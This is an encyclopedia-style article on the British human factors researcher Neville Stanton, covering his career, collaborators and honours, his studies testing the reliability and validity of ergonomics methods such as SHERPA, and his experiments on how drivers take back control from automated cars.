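# Neville Stanton: career and work in human factors engineering

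## Career, posts, honours and collaborators

Neville A. Stanton is a British psychologist and engineer who studies how people work with machines. He is Emeritus Professor of Human Factors in Transport at the University of Southampton, and his research covers cars, aircraft, railways, ships, military command and nuclear plants. He has written or edited dozens of books, many of them methods manuals. He helped design the driver interface for Jaguar's adaptive cruise control, which maintains a car's set speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. He also gave expert evidence in the litigation after the Ladbroke Grove rail accident. Since 2021 he has co-written studies of the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the broad range of cognitive tasks people can.

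Human factors, also called ergonomics, is the study of how people interact with machines, tasks and organisations. Specialists use it to design safer and more usable systems. *About this journal*, from the field's first major journal, *Ergonomics*, defines human factors and ergonomics as one discipline that aims to improve both the performance of the system and the health, safety and well-being of the people in it. For example, if pilots keep reaching for the wrong lever, a human factors specialist first examines the design of the levers.

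The terms "ergonomics method" and "sociotechnical system" recur throughout Stanton's work. An ergonomics method is a set procedure for describing, predicting or measuring how people perform with a device or system. In one such method, the analyst breaks a task into steps and asks what could go wrong at each. A sociotechnical system consists of people, technology and organisations that work together, which the analyst treats as a whole. A railway is an example if the analyst includes its drivers, signallers, managers and rules as well as its trains.

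*Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science*, a review of research on sociotechnical systems and safety, follows Hale and Hovden in dividing the history of safety science into ages. Until the Second World War, engineers relied on technical measures such as safety valves and machine guards. Analysts only later added human factors to the established methods of risk analysis, and interest in human factors grew during the 1980s. Stanton probably entered the field towards the end of that decade, since he counted some 25 years of projects in an interview from about 2012.

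### From retail management to a Southampton chair

Stanton first worked in retail management. His training included workshops led by organisational and occupational psychologists, and the idea of applying psychology to work interested him enough that he took evening classes at a local college, he said in the Careers in Psychology interview *Dr. Neville A. Stanton*. The classes led to a degree in occupational psychology at Hull University, where he read his first book on the subject, Hywel Murrell's *Men and Machines*, chapter by chapter in one-to-one sessions with his tutor. In *World War II and other historical influences*, Waterson (2011) counts Murrell among the founding fathers of British ergonomics.

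Stanton then took an MPhil in applied psychology and a PhD in human factors, both at Aston University. He lists these degrees without years on his consultancy site, Human Factors Expert, and his university profiles do not give the years either. Only his last degree, a Doctor of Science from Southampton in 2014, has a public date. According to a biography at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia, Southampton awarded it for his sustained contribution to developing and validating human factors methods.

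The same biography lists Aston, Brunel, Cornell and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as places he worked before or alongside Southampton, again without dates. His public profiles don't show when he was at the two American universities or in what capacity. Other records narrow down when he moved from Brunel to Southampton. A trade journal's news item, *Research contributes to advancements in air travel safety* (2008), quotes him as a professor in Brunel's School of Engineering and Design, and by 2011 he was at Southampton, where he won an internal award for supervising postgraduates. He most likely moved in 2009. Kirsten Revell, a researcher on a defence programme in which Brunel was a partner, graduated from Brunel that year and went to Southampton to work on the programme there, according to an author biography at the bookseller Akademibokhandeln.

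Stanton held the chair in human factors engineering at the University of Southampton. He must have given it up in 2019 or later, because the Sunshine Coast biography includes an award from that year and still lists him in the post. One Southampton page, *Professor Neville Stanton*, lists him as a visiting professor, while the current profile lists him as emeritus. Neither gives a date for the change.

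Stanton is chartered as a psychologist, an ergonomist and an engineer, though he says he trained formally in psychology and learned engineering during his career. Alongside his university post, he has worked as an independent consultant, advising organisations on safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe enough to operate) and investigating human error in accidents. He told Careers in Psychology that some engineers still resisted human factors, and that his own work had shown process improvements of 25 to 75 percent over traditional engineering. He named no study or measure for that figure, so it is best read as a practitioner's estimate.

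### The defence centre and the collaborators

The programme Revell worked on was the Human Factors Integration Defence Technology Centre (HFI-DTC). Human factors integration is the UK Ministry of Defence's process for considering people, as well as equipment, as part of military capability. The ministry conceived its technology centres after the break-up of its old research agency, part of which became Qinetiq. Each centre was a consortium of firms and universities, and the ministry and the members shared the cost. Penney, in *Human factors integration and electromagnetic remote sensing enter programme*, reported that the firm Aerosystems International led the HFI-DTC, with a contract worth about £8 million over three years and an option for three more. The members included Lockheed Martin's British arm, the missile maker MBDA, and the universities of Birmingham, Brunel and Cranfield.

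The centre's staff stayed at their own sites and shared results over a network, working through a plan of 92 research tasks. According to *DTC*, a University of Birmingham project record, the first phase ran from April 2003 to March 2006. The work was still going on at Southampton in 2009, when the centre also produced a handbook on people in systems. INCOSE (2016), the systems engineers' professional body, includes the handbook in its history of the ministry's guidance.

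Stanton has rarely worked alone. Southampton lists 24 people who completed doctorates under him between 1998 and 2017, and three of them became long-term co-authors. One of the three, Mark Young, finished in 2000 with a thesis on mental workload and vehicle automation. By then he and Stanton had written a guide to ergonomics methods, and they later studied how drivers behave with adaptive cruise control. Young later moved to Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch.

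Guy Walker completed a doctorate in 2003 on vehicle feedback, the information a driver gets from the car itself. Walker has since worked with Stanton on military command, road vehicles and the Ladbroke Grove accident, and took a post at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh. Paul Salmon completed a doctorate at Brunel in 2008 on distributed situation awareness, the view that knowledge of a situation is spread across the people and devices in a system rather than held by one person. Salmon went on to direct the Centre for Human Factors and Sociotechnical Systems at the University of the Sunshine Coast, according to Abbey's record for *New Paradigms in Ergonomics*.

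Chris Baber worked with Stanton as a colleague, not as a student. He headed an engineering school at Birmingham and specialised in wearable computers and sensor-based interaction, according to the University of Birmingham's *Sir Frederic Bartlett medal awarded to Professor Chris Baber*. He and Stanton modelled how long the signaller at Ladbroke Grove would have needed to respond to an alarm. Their universities' accounts of them do not cover how they first met.

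All four collaborators, with eight others, joined Stanton on a 2006 paper that set out distributed situation awareness as a theory. In *Editorial for Ergonomics, vol 50, issue 12* (2007), Roger Haslam, then co-ordinating editor of *Ergonomics*, called it a significant theoretical paper. Haslam also listed the five most cited papers from the journal's previous two volumes, two of which Stanton and Young co-wrote. The papers had only eight or nine citations each, but they were at most two years old.

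A bibliometric review from outside the group supports this. *Reducing maritime accidents in ships by tackling human error* ranked authors who write about human error and accidents by h-index, the largest number *h* such that an author has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. Stanton came first with 15, Salmon second with 14, and Walker was also near the top with 9. These scores overlap, since a paper that the three wrote together counts for each of them. They also measure how much other researchers use the work, not whether its predictions hold.

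The same caution applies even more to the fullest account of Stanton's career, a Festschrift (a collection of papers in a scholar's honour) published by the journal *Applied Ergonomics* in 2023. Salmon and Walker, who both wrote their doctorates under Stanton, introduced it in *Festschrift in Honour of Professor Neville Stanton* (2023) by charting what they called a "stellar career". Because the contributors were his collaborators, colleagues, friends, and current and former students, the collection is weak evidence on whether the methods work, though it is a good guide to who worked with whom and on what.

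Stanton's partnerships have continued since his Southampton chair ended. Salmon, Burns and colleagues (2025) discussed the discipline's current challenges in *The Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors at 75*, and six of Stanton's seventeen co-authors on that paper had been his research students.

### The books and the journal

Many of Stanton's books are for people who apply human factors in practice. *Human factors methods* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2005) is a manual for students and practitioners. It describes more than ninety methods for designing and evaluating products and systems, sorted by category, with instructions for carrying them out. Stanton has taught from it, and a second edition followed in 2013. *A Guide to Methodology in Ergonomics* (1999), written with Young, and the *Handbook of Human Factors and Ergonomics Methods* (2005), which Stanton edited with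 four others, have a similar purpose.

Other books are mainly for researchers, and several share their subjects with his students' theses. For instance, *Distributed Situation Awareness* (2009) shares its subject with Salmon's thesis, and *Vehicle Feedback and Driver Situation Awareness* (2018) with Walker's. Several books on command and control are for defence readers, and Stanton edited a series on human factors in defence for the publisher Ashgate. He also edited *Advances in Human Aspects of Transportation* almost every year from 2014, while co-chairing a conference on human factors in transport.

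Counts of Stanton's books vary by source and date. The interview of about 2012 gives 14, a later biography at the bookseller Hoepli over 30, Southampton's profile over 40, and the Sunshine Coast biography 45. The highest current figure is over 60, which expressly includes books he edited. New books explain part of the rise. But by 2012 he had written about a dozen books and edited about as many, so the figure of 14 probably leaves out most of the edited ones.

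Stanton was one of several editors of *Ergonomics*, although Southampton's profile lists him as "Editor", which could suggest that he ran the journal. In *Editorial for Ergonomics, vol 50, issue 1* (2006), Haslam announced a new team to replace the retiring general editor. Sue Hignett, Neil Mansfield, Stanton and Leon Straker joined Christine Haslegrave, who was already an editor, with Haslam co-ordinating. Haslam's *Ergonomics at 60* (2017) names the seven people who had overseen the journal since 1957, and Stanton is not among them. He served from 2007 until at least 2014, because the Hoepli biography calls him a current editor and mentions his Southampton doctorate of that year. The journal's anniversary history contains no announcement of his departure, but a list of editors from 2023 or later omits him. Walker is on that list as book reviews editor, and Salmon and Young are on the editorial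 board.

### Honours

Most of Stanton's honours come from one professional body, the Ergonomics Society, which later became the Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors and then, with its Royal Charter in 2014, the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors. The reasons for the honours in the table come from Stanton's own list at Human Factors Expert.

| Year | Honour | Awarding body | Reason | Personal or shared |
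|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Informatics Divisional Premium | Institution of Electrical Engineers | Paper on engineering psychology and system safety | Shared with co-authors |
| 2001 | Otto Edholm Award | Ergonomics Society | Research in basic and applied ergonomics | Personal |
| 2006 or 2007 | Hodgson Prize and Bronze Award | Royal Aeronautical Society | Paper on pilot errors that flight-deck design induces | Shared with six colleagues |
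| 2007 or 2008 | President's Medal | Ergonomics Society | Research of the HFI-DTC | Group award |
| 2012 | Sir Frederic Bartlett Medal | Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors | Lifetime contribution to theory and practice | Personal |
| 2018 | President's Medal | Chartered Institute | Research of the Southampton human factors team, which he led | Group award |
| 2019 | William Floyd Medal | Chartered Institute | Putting research on rail level crossings into practice | Shared with four colleagues |

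Sources disagree by a year on the dates of two of these. Southampton dates the aeronautical award to 2007, but Stanton gives 2006, as does *Royal Aeronautical Society Bronze Award (2006) including Hodgson Prize*, Coventry University's record for Don Harris, who shared the award with Stanton, Young, Salmon and three others. The society's rules may explain the difference. According to the Royal Aeronautical Society's *RAeS Written Paper Prize Winners*, it gives paper prizes for work published in its journal in the previous calendar year. The group's paper, *Predicting design induced pilot error using HET (human error template)* (2006), came out in February 2006, so the prize would ordinarily have been awarded in 2007.

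Stanton's first President's Medal was probably awarded in 2008. His site gives 2007, but Southampton gives 2008, as does Coventry University's *Ergonomics Society President's Medal*, which records the same medal for Harris as a member of the centre. The society created the medal for institutions and organisational groups, as University of Cambridge's *Patient safety research wins award* explains in reporting an earlier winner, though biographies often list the first medal as if Stanton had won it alone. The same rule applies to the 2018 medal.

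The Bartlett Medal is the most significant individual honour on the list. Named after Cambridge's first professor of experimental psychology, it is given by the institute for major contributions to ergonomics. Baber has also received it. Stanton shared the Floyd Medal with Salmon, Gemma Read, Michael Lenné and Thomas Triggs for a project, funded by the Australian Research Council, that used systems-based methods to reduce deaths and injuries at railway level crossings.

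## Tests of whether ergonomics methods work

Stanton's manuals explain how to carry out ergonomics methods, but an analyst can follow the instructions exactly and still get the wrong answer. From the 1990s, he and his colleagues tested the methods for reliability (how consistent the results are when the same analyst repeats a method or another analyst uses it) and validity (how closely a method's predictions match what people then do).

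Stanton and Young compare reliability and validity to a marksman's shooting in their 1999 *Nature* paper *What price ergonomics?* Reliability is how tightly the shots group, and validity is how close they land to the centre of the target. A method can be reliable without being valid, just as a rifle with a bent sight can put every shot in the same wrong place. A valid method must also be reliable, because a method that gives a different answer each time cannot keep giving the right one.

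### How SHERPA predicts errors

Much of the testing concerned SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach. David Embrey presented it in 1986 at a conference on nuclear power in Knoxville, Tennessee. Stanton did not invent it, but he and his colleagues tested how well it worked on ticket machines, car radios and cockpits.

SHERPA starts with hierarchical task analysis, a technique that Annett, Duncan and two colleagues published in 1971. The analyst writes down the user's goal and splits it into smaller goals until only simple operations remain, then adds plans that give the order of the operations. For a car radio, the goal "listen to a chosen station" might split into switching on, setting the volume and tuning, and tuning might split into choosing a waveband and turning a knob.

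The analyst then takes each bottom-level step in turn. Harris, Stanton and colleagues, in *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*, set out the procedure:

1. Classify the step as an action, a retrieval of information, a check, a selection or a communication.
2. Go through the list of errors for that class and keep the credible ones, meaning those the analyst judges possible. There are ten errors for actions, such as moving a control the wrong way, but only two for selections (choosing wrongly and not choosing at all).
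3. Write down the consequence of each credible error.
4. Note any later step at which the user could recover from it.
5. Rate its likelihood as low (it hardly ever happens), medium (it has happened once or twice) or high (it happens often), and rate how critical it is on a similar scale.
6. Suggest a remedy, usually a change to the design.

Suppose the step is "turn the volume knob clockwise", which is an action. An analyst might find two of the ten action errors credible and fill in the table like this (the entries are invented):

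| Error | Consequence | Recovery | Likelihood | Criticality | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver turns the knob the wrong way | Sound fades | Immediate: turn it back | Medium | Low | Mark the direction on the knob |
| Driver turns the tuning knob instead | Radio loses the station, and the driver looks down to find it | Retune | Medium | High | Move the knobs apart and give them different shapes |

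The weak point is the second stage of the procedure. Another analyst with the same training and the same task analysis might think that drivers never confuse the two knobs, and so leave out the second row.

### The radio-cassette study

Before testing the methods, Stanton and Young asked practitioners what evidence they already had. *Is Utility in the Mind of the Beholder?* (1998) reports that only 18 of the 163 members of the Ergonomics Society's professional register replied to their survey. Those 18 had used 27 methods between them, most often questionnaires, interviews and observation, and none could point to published evidence that a method was reliable or valid. The sample is too small to represent the profession as a whole, but people who answer a long questionnaire about methods are probably more interested in methods than their colleagues, who would therefore be unlikely to know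 of more evidence.

For the same paper, Stanton and Young taught 11 methods to nine young people from Southampton's engineering faculty, who then applied each one to a Ford radio-cassette player. Hierarchical task analysis and SHERPA (called Predictive Human Error Analysis in the paper) each took more than three hours to learn and more than three hours to apply. A questionnaire took less than 20 minutes to learn and less than 20 minutes to apply. Practitioners seem to have chosen methods for speed and ease, with no way of knowing how much accuracy they gave up.

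The *Nature* paper reported accuracy figures. Eight people trained in each method predicted how users would get on with a radio-cassette machine, and the researchers watched 30 people use it. They classified the results as hits (predicted and observed), false alarms (predicted but not observed), misses (observed but not predicted) and correct rejections (neither). Each method yielded between 500 and 1,650 data points. The table lists the results in order of validity.

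| Method | Reliability | Validity | Highest validity possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keystroke level model | 0.916 | 0.769 | not applicable |
| Observation (times) | 0.890 | 0.729 | not applicable |
| Questionnaires | 0.578 | 0.615 | not applicable |
| Link analysis | 0.830 | 0.356 | 0.572 |
| SHERPA | 0.392 | 0.238 | 0.922 |
| Checklists | 0.307 | 0.206 | 0.659 |
| Hierarchical task analysis | 0.226 | 0.188 | 0.937 |
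| Heuristics (unaided expert judgement) | 0.471 | 0.087 | 0.464 |
| Repertory grids | 0.562 | 0.078 | 0.681 |
| Interviews | 0.449 | −0.112 | 0.422 |
| Observation (errors) | 0.890 | −0.141 | 0.343 |

The keystroke level model scored highest on both measures, but it has an easier job than SHERPA. It adds up standard times for key presses, hand movements and moments of thought to predict how long a task takes without errors. Observing errors was the clearest example of a consistent but inaccurate method, since it was highly reliable but its predictions ran slightly opposite to what users did. Hierarchical task analysis scored poorly on both measures. This is less serious than it looks because the method is mainly meant to describe a task for other methods to work on, but a poor description still weakens any analysis based on it, including a SHERPA analysis.

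The top three validity figures are ordinary (Pearson) correlations. The rest are phi coefficients, which measure the agreement between two yes-or-no judgements. With H hits, F false alarms, M misses and C correct rejections, the formula is:

φ = (H × C − F × M) / √[(H + F)(M + C)(H + M)(F + C)]

In an invented example, an analyst considers 100 possible errors and predicts 20 of them, and users make 10. Six of the predictions come true, giving 6 hits, 14 false alarms, 4 misses and 76 correct rejections. The numerator of phi is 6 × 76 − 14 × 4 = 400. The denominator is the square root of 20 × 80 × 10 × 90, which is 1,200, so phi is 0.33.

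This analyst could not have scored 1, because anyone who predicts 20 errors when only 10 occur must raise at least 10 false alarms. The highest possible score for those totals, or ceiling, is 800 / 1,200, which is 0.67. The last column of the table gives the ceiling for each method. SHERPA's ceiling was 0.922, so a low ceiling does not account for its score of 0.238. Link analysis, which traces the order in which a user moves between controls, reached more than 60 percent of its ceiling.

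Every validity figure except the one for repertory grids was statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the hundreds of data points for each method came from the same eight analysts judging a single device. Stanton and Young acknowledged the small numbers but said ergonomists usually work with numbers like these. That supports treating the study as a realistic trial, but the second and third decimal places of the validity figures still aren't meaningful.

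### What a weak method is worth

A method with low validity might still pay for itself if good design earns enough. Stanton and Young put this into a formula for the utility of a method, meaning its net value in money:

utility = (validity × expected gain) − cost

They assumed that choosing a good design over an average one gains $500,000 a year, and that building and assessing prototypes costs $100,000. For the keystroke level model, 0.769 × $500,000 − $100,000 gives a profit of $284,500. For repertory grids, in which people rate versions of a product on qualities that matter to its operation, 0.078 × $500,000 − $100,000 gives a loss of $61,000. The paper treats repertory grids as the least valid method, but interviews and the observation of errors scored below zero and would lose even more.

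With these sums, a method breaks even at a validity of 0.2. SHERPA would make $19,000 and hierarchical task analysis would lose $6,000, but these amounts are too small to rely on with data from eight analysts. The formula is more useful for checking optimistic business cases. Stanton and Young cite a textbook example in which a usability assessment costing $171,445 leads to savings of $592,635, an apparent profit of more than $400,000 that depends on the method being perfectly valid. Under their formula, a method with a validity below about 0.29 would lose money in the first year, and seven of the eleven rows in the table are below that.

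The formula holds only if the gain rises in proportion to the validity coefficient, so that a method with a validity of 0.5 captures half the available money. Stanton and Young offer no data from real products showing this. They also assume that every method costs $100,000, although their own training study found large differences in the time each one takes. A method can also predict one thing well, such as the time a task takes, when buyers care about another. Stanton and Young left manufacturers to put in their own figures, which is probably the right use for the formula because a team then has to state what it expects a method to earn.

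### Students, vending machines and pilots

SHERPA did better in later studies, partly because they scored it differently. Stanton and Baber's *Error by design* (2002) compared three groups of 36 students who predicted the errors people would make when buying a 24p chocolate bar from a vending machine with a 50p coin. One group used SHERPA. Another used Task Analysis for Error Identification (TAFEI), which maps the user's actions onto the machine's states to identify wrong moves between those states. The third relied on judgement after a general lecture and video on human error. The researchers checked the predictions against 75 real purchases, in which they had seen nine types of error.

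Both structured methods beat unaided judgement, but the students using them had an extra hour of training and a ready-made task analysis, which may explain some of their advantage. SHERPA users scored the most hits but raised more false alarms than TAFEI users. Stanton and Baber found that novices with SHERPA typically predict many more errors than occur. In a second experiment, 25 students repeated a SHERPA analysis on three occasions and 36 did the same with TAFEI. The correlations between occasions were moderate, at 0.4 to 0.6.

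Experts may do better. Stanton and Baber also describe their earlier study of London Underground ticket machines, which covered more than 300 observed transactions. An expert using SHERPA predicted 12 types of error, nine of which occurred, and an expert using TAFEI predicted ten, all of which occurred. But only two analysts took part, so the result may reflect their skill more than the methods.

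Harris and colleagues applied SHERPA to the cockpit, where regulators wanted a way to check new designs for errors that the design encourages. Eight graduate engineers with no aviation background predicted the errors pilots might make during an automatic landing at New Orleans, and did so again four weeks later. The researchers then surveyed 46 pilots from three British airlines about errors they had made, or knew a colleague had made, in the same type of aircraft. The pilots reported 57 types of error, of which the engineers had together predicted 52.

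In the researchers' sample SHERPA table, one predicted error is that a pilot sets the airspeed with the heading knob, and the autopilot turns the aircraft off its approach path. The suggested remedies are better labels and more space between the knobs. In the survey, 78 percent of the pilots said they had made this mistake. The table lists its likelihood as only medium, so the analysis predicted the error but underestimated how common it was.

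Harris and colleagues scored each engineer with a sensitivity index, which averages the share of real errors predicted and the share of non-errors correctly left out:

sensitivity = ½ × [H / (H + M) + 1 − F / (F + C)]

The engineers averaged 0.68 the first time and 0.71 the second, and the correlation between the two sessions was about 0.7. These scores are on the sensitivity index, so they can't be compared directly with SHERPA's phi of 0.238 in *Nature*. Random guessing scores about 0.5 on the index and about 0 on phi. The invented analyst above, with a phi of 0.33, would score 0.72 on the index. The engineers' own counts from the first session give an average phi of roughly 0.36, a modest improvement on the radio study.

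Some of that improvement probably comes from the design of the test. The researchers gave the engineers a finished task analysis and drew many of the survey questions from the same analysis, so predictions and questions were likely to overlap. An error also counted as real if even one pilot had made it or heard of it, so more predictions were scored as correct.

When Harris and colleagues pooled the predictions, the score rose to about 0.9, with 52 hits, 5 misses and 4 false alarms. But each engineer working alone had raised at least 27 false alarms. Harris and colleagues must therefore have counted errors differently in the pooled table, presumably more broadly, so pooling alone cannot explain the rise to 0.9.

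These papers disagree about whether false alarms matter. One engineer's hits rose from 62 to 98 in the second session, while false alarms rose from 76 to 116. Harris and colleagues consider that a good trade in a safety-critical industry, where a missed error can kill. Stanton and Baber worried that too many false alarms could ruin the method's credibility. The answer depends on how much work a false alarm creates, which could be a few minutes' discussion of a label or the redesign of a control panel.

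Stanton's group also built a method specifically for cockpits, the Human Error Template (HET). The prize-winning paper that introduced it, *Predicting design induced pilot error using HET (human error template)*, compared it with SHERPA, the Human Error in Systems Tool (HEIST), and a human-error version of the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a technique from the process industries. HET outperformed all three when the researchers checked predictions against errors that pilots had reported during approach and landing in a highly automated airliner. In *Predicting pilot error*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2009) again compared HET with three existing methods on an approach and landing task, and examined whether combining several analysts and methods improves prediction.

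These results favour HET for cockpits, but its inventors ran both comparisons on the kind of task they had designed it for, whereas SHERPA came from nuclear and petrochemical plants. A stronger test would have an independent team apply all four methods to a different aircraft.

### The dispute over testing

Stanton wanted every method to come with evidence of this kind, as psychological tests do. In 2014 a journal devoted a special issue to an article by Heimrich Kanis on the reliability and validity of findings in ergonomics research. Stanton (2014), in *Commentary on the paper by Heimrich Kanis*, focused instead on the methods that produce those findings. He argued for more standard reporting so that analysts could compare methods. He accepted that the testing would never be complete, because methods change and people use them in new fields.

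Two years later, Stanton checked whether the field had responded to the *Nature* paper. In *On the reliability and validity of, and training in, ergonomics methods* (2016), he reviewed the methods books published since then and found "very little change".

Some of his closest colleagues doubt that every method needs the same proof. In *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* (Salmon, Read and colleagues, 2020), seven researchers, including Stanton, separately answered the same questions about methods for analysing whole sociotechnical systems. Gemma Read drew on a distinction made by John Annett, one of the creators of hierarchical task analysis, between methods that measure something, such as workload, and methods for understanding a complex system. A method that measures something should give the same figure whoever uses it, but Read thought it might be wrong to hold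 the second kind of method to that standard.

Paul Salmon's objection was more practical. When a front-line worker, a manager and a regulator each analyse the same system, they produce very different results because each knows a different part of it. The combined analysis is richer than any single one. Such differences count as poor reliability by the usual measure, but Salmon considered the combined analysis more valid.

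Stanton replied that he was concerned anyone had to ask the question, since engineers would not take seriously a profession that didn't know whether its methods worked. He conceded that high reliability may be undesirable when analysts use a method to generate ideas, because it narrows the range of alternatives. On a large safety-critical project, however, several analysts' results have to fit together.

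Salmon's example is a good argument against testing analysts one at a time, but not against testing altogether. A second panel with the same mix of people could analyse the same system, and researchers could compare the two panels' results with each other and with what later happens. The harder obstacle is the time and effort that testing takes. Salmon said that participants often have to do a long analysis twice, that the researchers may need a panel of experts to judge it, and that the data from one recent study took well over six months to analyse.

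In *Making ergonomics accountable*, Baber and Young (2021) looked back on Stanton's campaign. They wrote that occupational psychologists expect their selection tests to show acceptable reliability, but that this expectation is still "somewhat alien" to ergonomics. They credited Stanton with raising the issue and showing how to test ergonomics methods, and concluded that the field still had much to do. Their conclusion about the field is more convincing because both are long-standing co-authors of his, with every reason to be generous about his influence.

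Stanton has continued to publish unfavorable results about ergonomics methods. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, by Hulme and Stanton, compares three methods for predicting risks. All three showed weak to moderate stability and accuracy, with no statistically significant difference between them.

Practitioners still use SHERPA. *Predicting and preventing human error* (2025), a guide from the consultancy Human Reliability, recommends it to designers of medical devices as a structured, evidence-based method. The studies with students and engineers partly support this, since people who used SHERPA predicted errors better than chance and better than unaided judgement. But those studies used a radio, a vending machine and a cockpit, so a team designing an infusion pump would still need to watch people use the pump.

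## Experiments on drivers and automated cars

In their research on automated cars, Stanton and his colleagues mostly studied drivers' behaviour directly, rather than comparing it with predictions as they did when testing ergonomics methods. They put drivers in a simulator or a real car and recorded how the drivers took back control from the automation.

The work began with adaptive cruise control, which reached the market in the mid-1990s. Young and Stanton explain in *Taking the load off* (2004) that, unlike conventional cruise control, it adjusts the car's speed to the vehicle ahead. The driver still steers and must notice when the system cannot handle a situation. If the sensor stops detecting the car ahead and the system holds its speed, only the driver can brake.

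Engineers classify such systems on a scale from SAE, the Society of Automotive Engineers. At Level 0 the driver does everything. A Level 1 system, such as adaptive cruise control, controls either speed or steering. A Level 2 system controls both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the car watches the road, but the driver must take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no driver within set conditions, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere.

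A driver supervising an automated car is likely to react more slowly than one driving manually, who is already judging the gap and has a foot near the brake. The supervisor has to notice the hazard, realise that the car is not dealing with it, and then move to the pedal.

### Cruise control failure in the simulator

In 1997, Stanton, Young and McCaulder published one of the first experiments on how drivers retake control when automation fails. Drivers in a simulator used adaptive cruise control until it failed in an emergency, then had to retake control to avoid a collision. The system had reduced their mental workload, and about a third of them crashed. In *Automotive automation* (1997), Young and Stanton reported similar early results from the Southampton Driving Simulator and attributed them to underload, which is too little mental work to keep a driver effective.

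A simulator is the only safe place to run this test, and it lets researchers give every driver the same failure, but it cannot show how often drivers would crash on the road. People in a simulator know they cannot be hurt, which may make them careless. They also experience a failure within a short session, whereas an owner might use the system for months without one and be even less prepared when it fails.

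Young and Stanton (2007), in *Back to the future*, measured how quickly skilled and unskilled drivers braked in a simulator under two levels of automation. In his Southampton doctoral thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, Alexander Eriksson (2017) compares their figures with earlier research. He reports that drivers took 2.13 seconds on average with adaptive cruise control and 2.48 seconds when the car also assisted with steering. Manual drivers in other studies took about one second to respond to sudden braking ahead. At 70 mph, a car travels roughly 35 to 47 metres in the extra 1.1 to 1.5 seconds.

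That comparison mixes experiments with different drivers and hazards, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Part of the delay may also be reasonable, because the automation failed just as the car in front braked, and a driver who expects the system to brake will naturally wait a moment to see whether it does.

A better display might shorten that wait. Stanton, Dunoyer and Leatherland (2011) studied Stop & Go adaptive cruise control for Jaguar. The system can bring a car to a halt, so it works in queues. The researchers compared three displays: an icon, a flashing icon and a picture of what the radar had detected. Drivers correctly identified more changes with the radar picture, but it also took more mental effort. If underload is part of the problem, some extra effort may do no harm, provided the display doesn't keep drivers' eyes off the road.

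### The theory that attention shrinks

Young and Stanton proposed that people's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands less of them, an idea they called malleable attentional resources theory. This would explain why drivers can perform worse when their job gets easier. If capacity were fixed, a driver with less to do would have more attention to spare for an emergency.

In an invented example, a driver has 100 units of attention and manual driving uses 70 of them. The driver can therefore handle an emergency that needs 90. Automation then cuts the demand to 30 units, and over time the driver's capacity falls to 50. When the automation fails, the driver can no longer handle the same emergency.

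Young and Stanton published their main test in 2002. Drivers in a simulator used four levels of automation and did a second task whenever they had attention to spare. The researchers recorded eye movements to measure how many correct answers drivers gave per second of looking at the second task. This rate fell as mental workload fell. If attentional capacity were fixed, the rate should have stayed about the same across the levels of automation, so Young and Stanton concluded that capacity had shrunk.

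Drivers with little else to do may also give fewer answers per second because they look at the second task without hurrying, not because their capacity has shrunk. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that such drivers cannot speed up when they need to.

The slow braking observed in 2007 fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler idea that drivers trust the system and stop checking it. Evidence from planned handovers is less favourable to the theory. In one simulator experiment, researchers considered shrinking attention as one of three hypotheses about the moments after a driver resumes control. They found no difference in drivers' ability to avoid an accident, even five seconds after the handover. This suggests that any shrinkage is small or short-lived when the handover is orderly, but it doesn't refute the theory, because a warning may restore attention before the driver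 needs it.

A newer experiment also supports the simpler explanation. Psychologists at Macquarie University in Sydney had people travel about six kilometres in a simulator, in automated and manual modes. Downes (2025) reports in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* that people in automated mode rated their awareness of the situation higher, yet travelled further before reacting to hazards. This was true of hazards they could anticipate, such as a car with its indicator on, and of surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

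George Nasser, who led the Macquarie study, attributes the effect to growing trust and less monitoring, so his results support Stanton's warning about supervising drivers but not Stanton's explanation for it. They also raise a practical problem, because drivers who feel more alert than they are have no reason to correct themselves. A more direct test of the theory would give some supervising drivers a task that lets them keep watching the road, such as a spoken quiz. If capacity shrinks when drivers have too little to do, these drivers should react faster than idle ones.

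### How long drivers take to take over

Most researchers had studied takeovers in emergencies. Eriksson reviewed 25 papers and found that drivers typically had about six seconds' warning of a hazard and took about three seconds to respond. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) wanted to know how long drivers take to take back control when there is no emergency, for example when a car is about to leave the motorway.

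The researchers tested 26 drivers aged 20 to 52 in a stationary Jaguar XJ with the road projected around it. Each driver made two automated trips at 70 mph, watching the system on one and reading a magazine on the other. Every 30 to 45 seconds, an icon and a computer-generated voice asked the driver to take control or hand it back, which gave about 12 takeovers per trip. The researchers told drivers to comply only when they felt safe.

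| Takeover time (seconds) | Median | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages in earlier papers | 2.47 | 1.14 | 15.00 |
| Watching the system | 4.57 | 1.98 | 25.75 |
| Reading | 6.06 | 3.18 | 20.99 |

Reading added about 1.5 seconds to the median takeover time. But the slowest takeover came from someone who was only watching, so distraction cannot account for every long delay. The instruction to wait until it felt safe probably explains some of them. The times are useful for planned handovers, where drivers can choose their moment, but are little guide to the fastest they could manage. The frequent requests also kept drivers ready, so someone who has heard no request for an hour could well be slower.

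In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton said that designers had to accommodate "the full range of response times", not just the average. Eriksson warned that a seven-second lead time, taken from studies of emergencies, could make drivers swerve or brake harshly in ordinary traffic.

Later research supports the point about range. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that a minority of drivers typically take much longer than the average. They concluded that no fixed warning time suits everyone, and proposed that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. Giving everyone a very long warning has a drawback, because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm.

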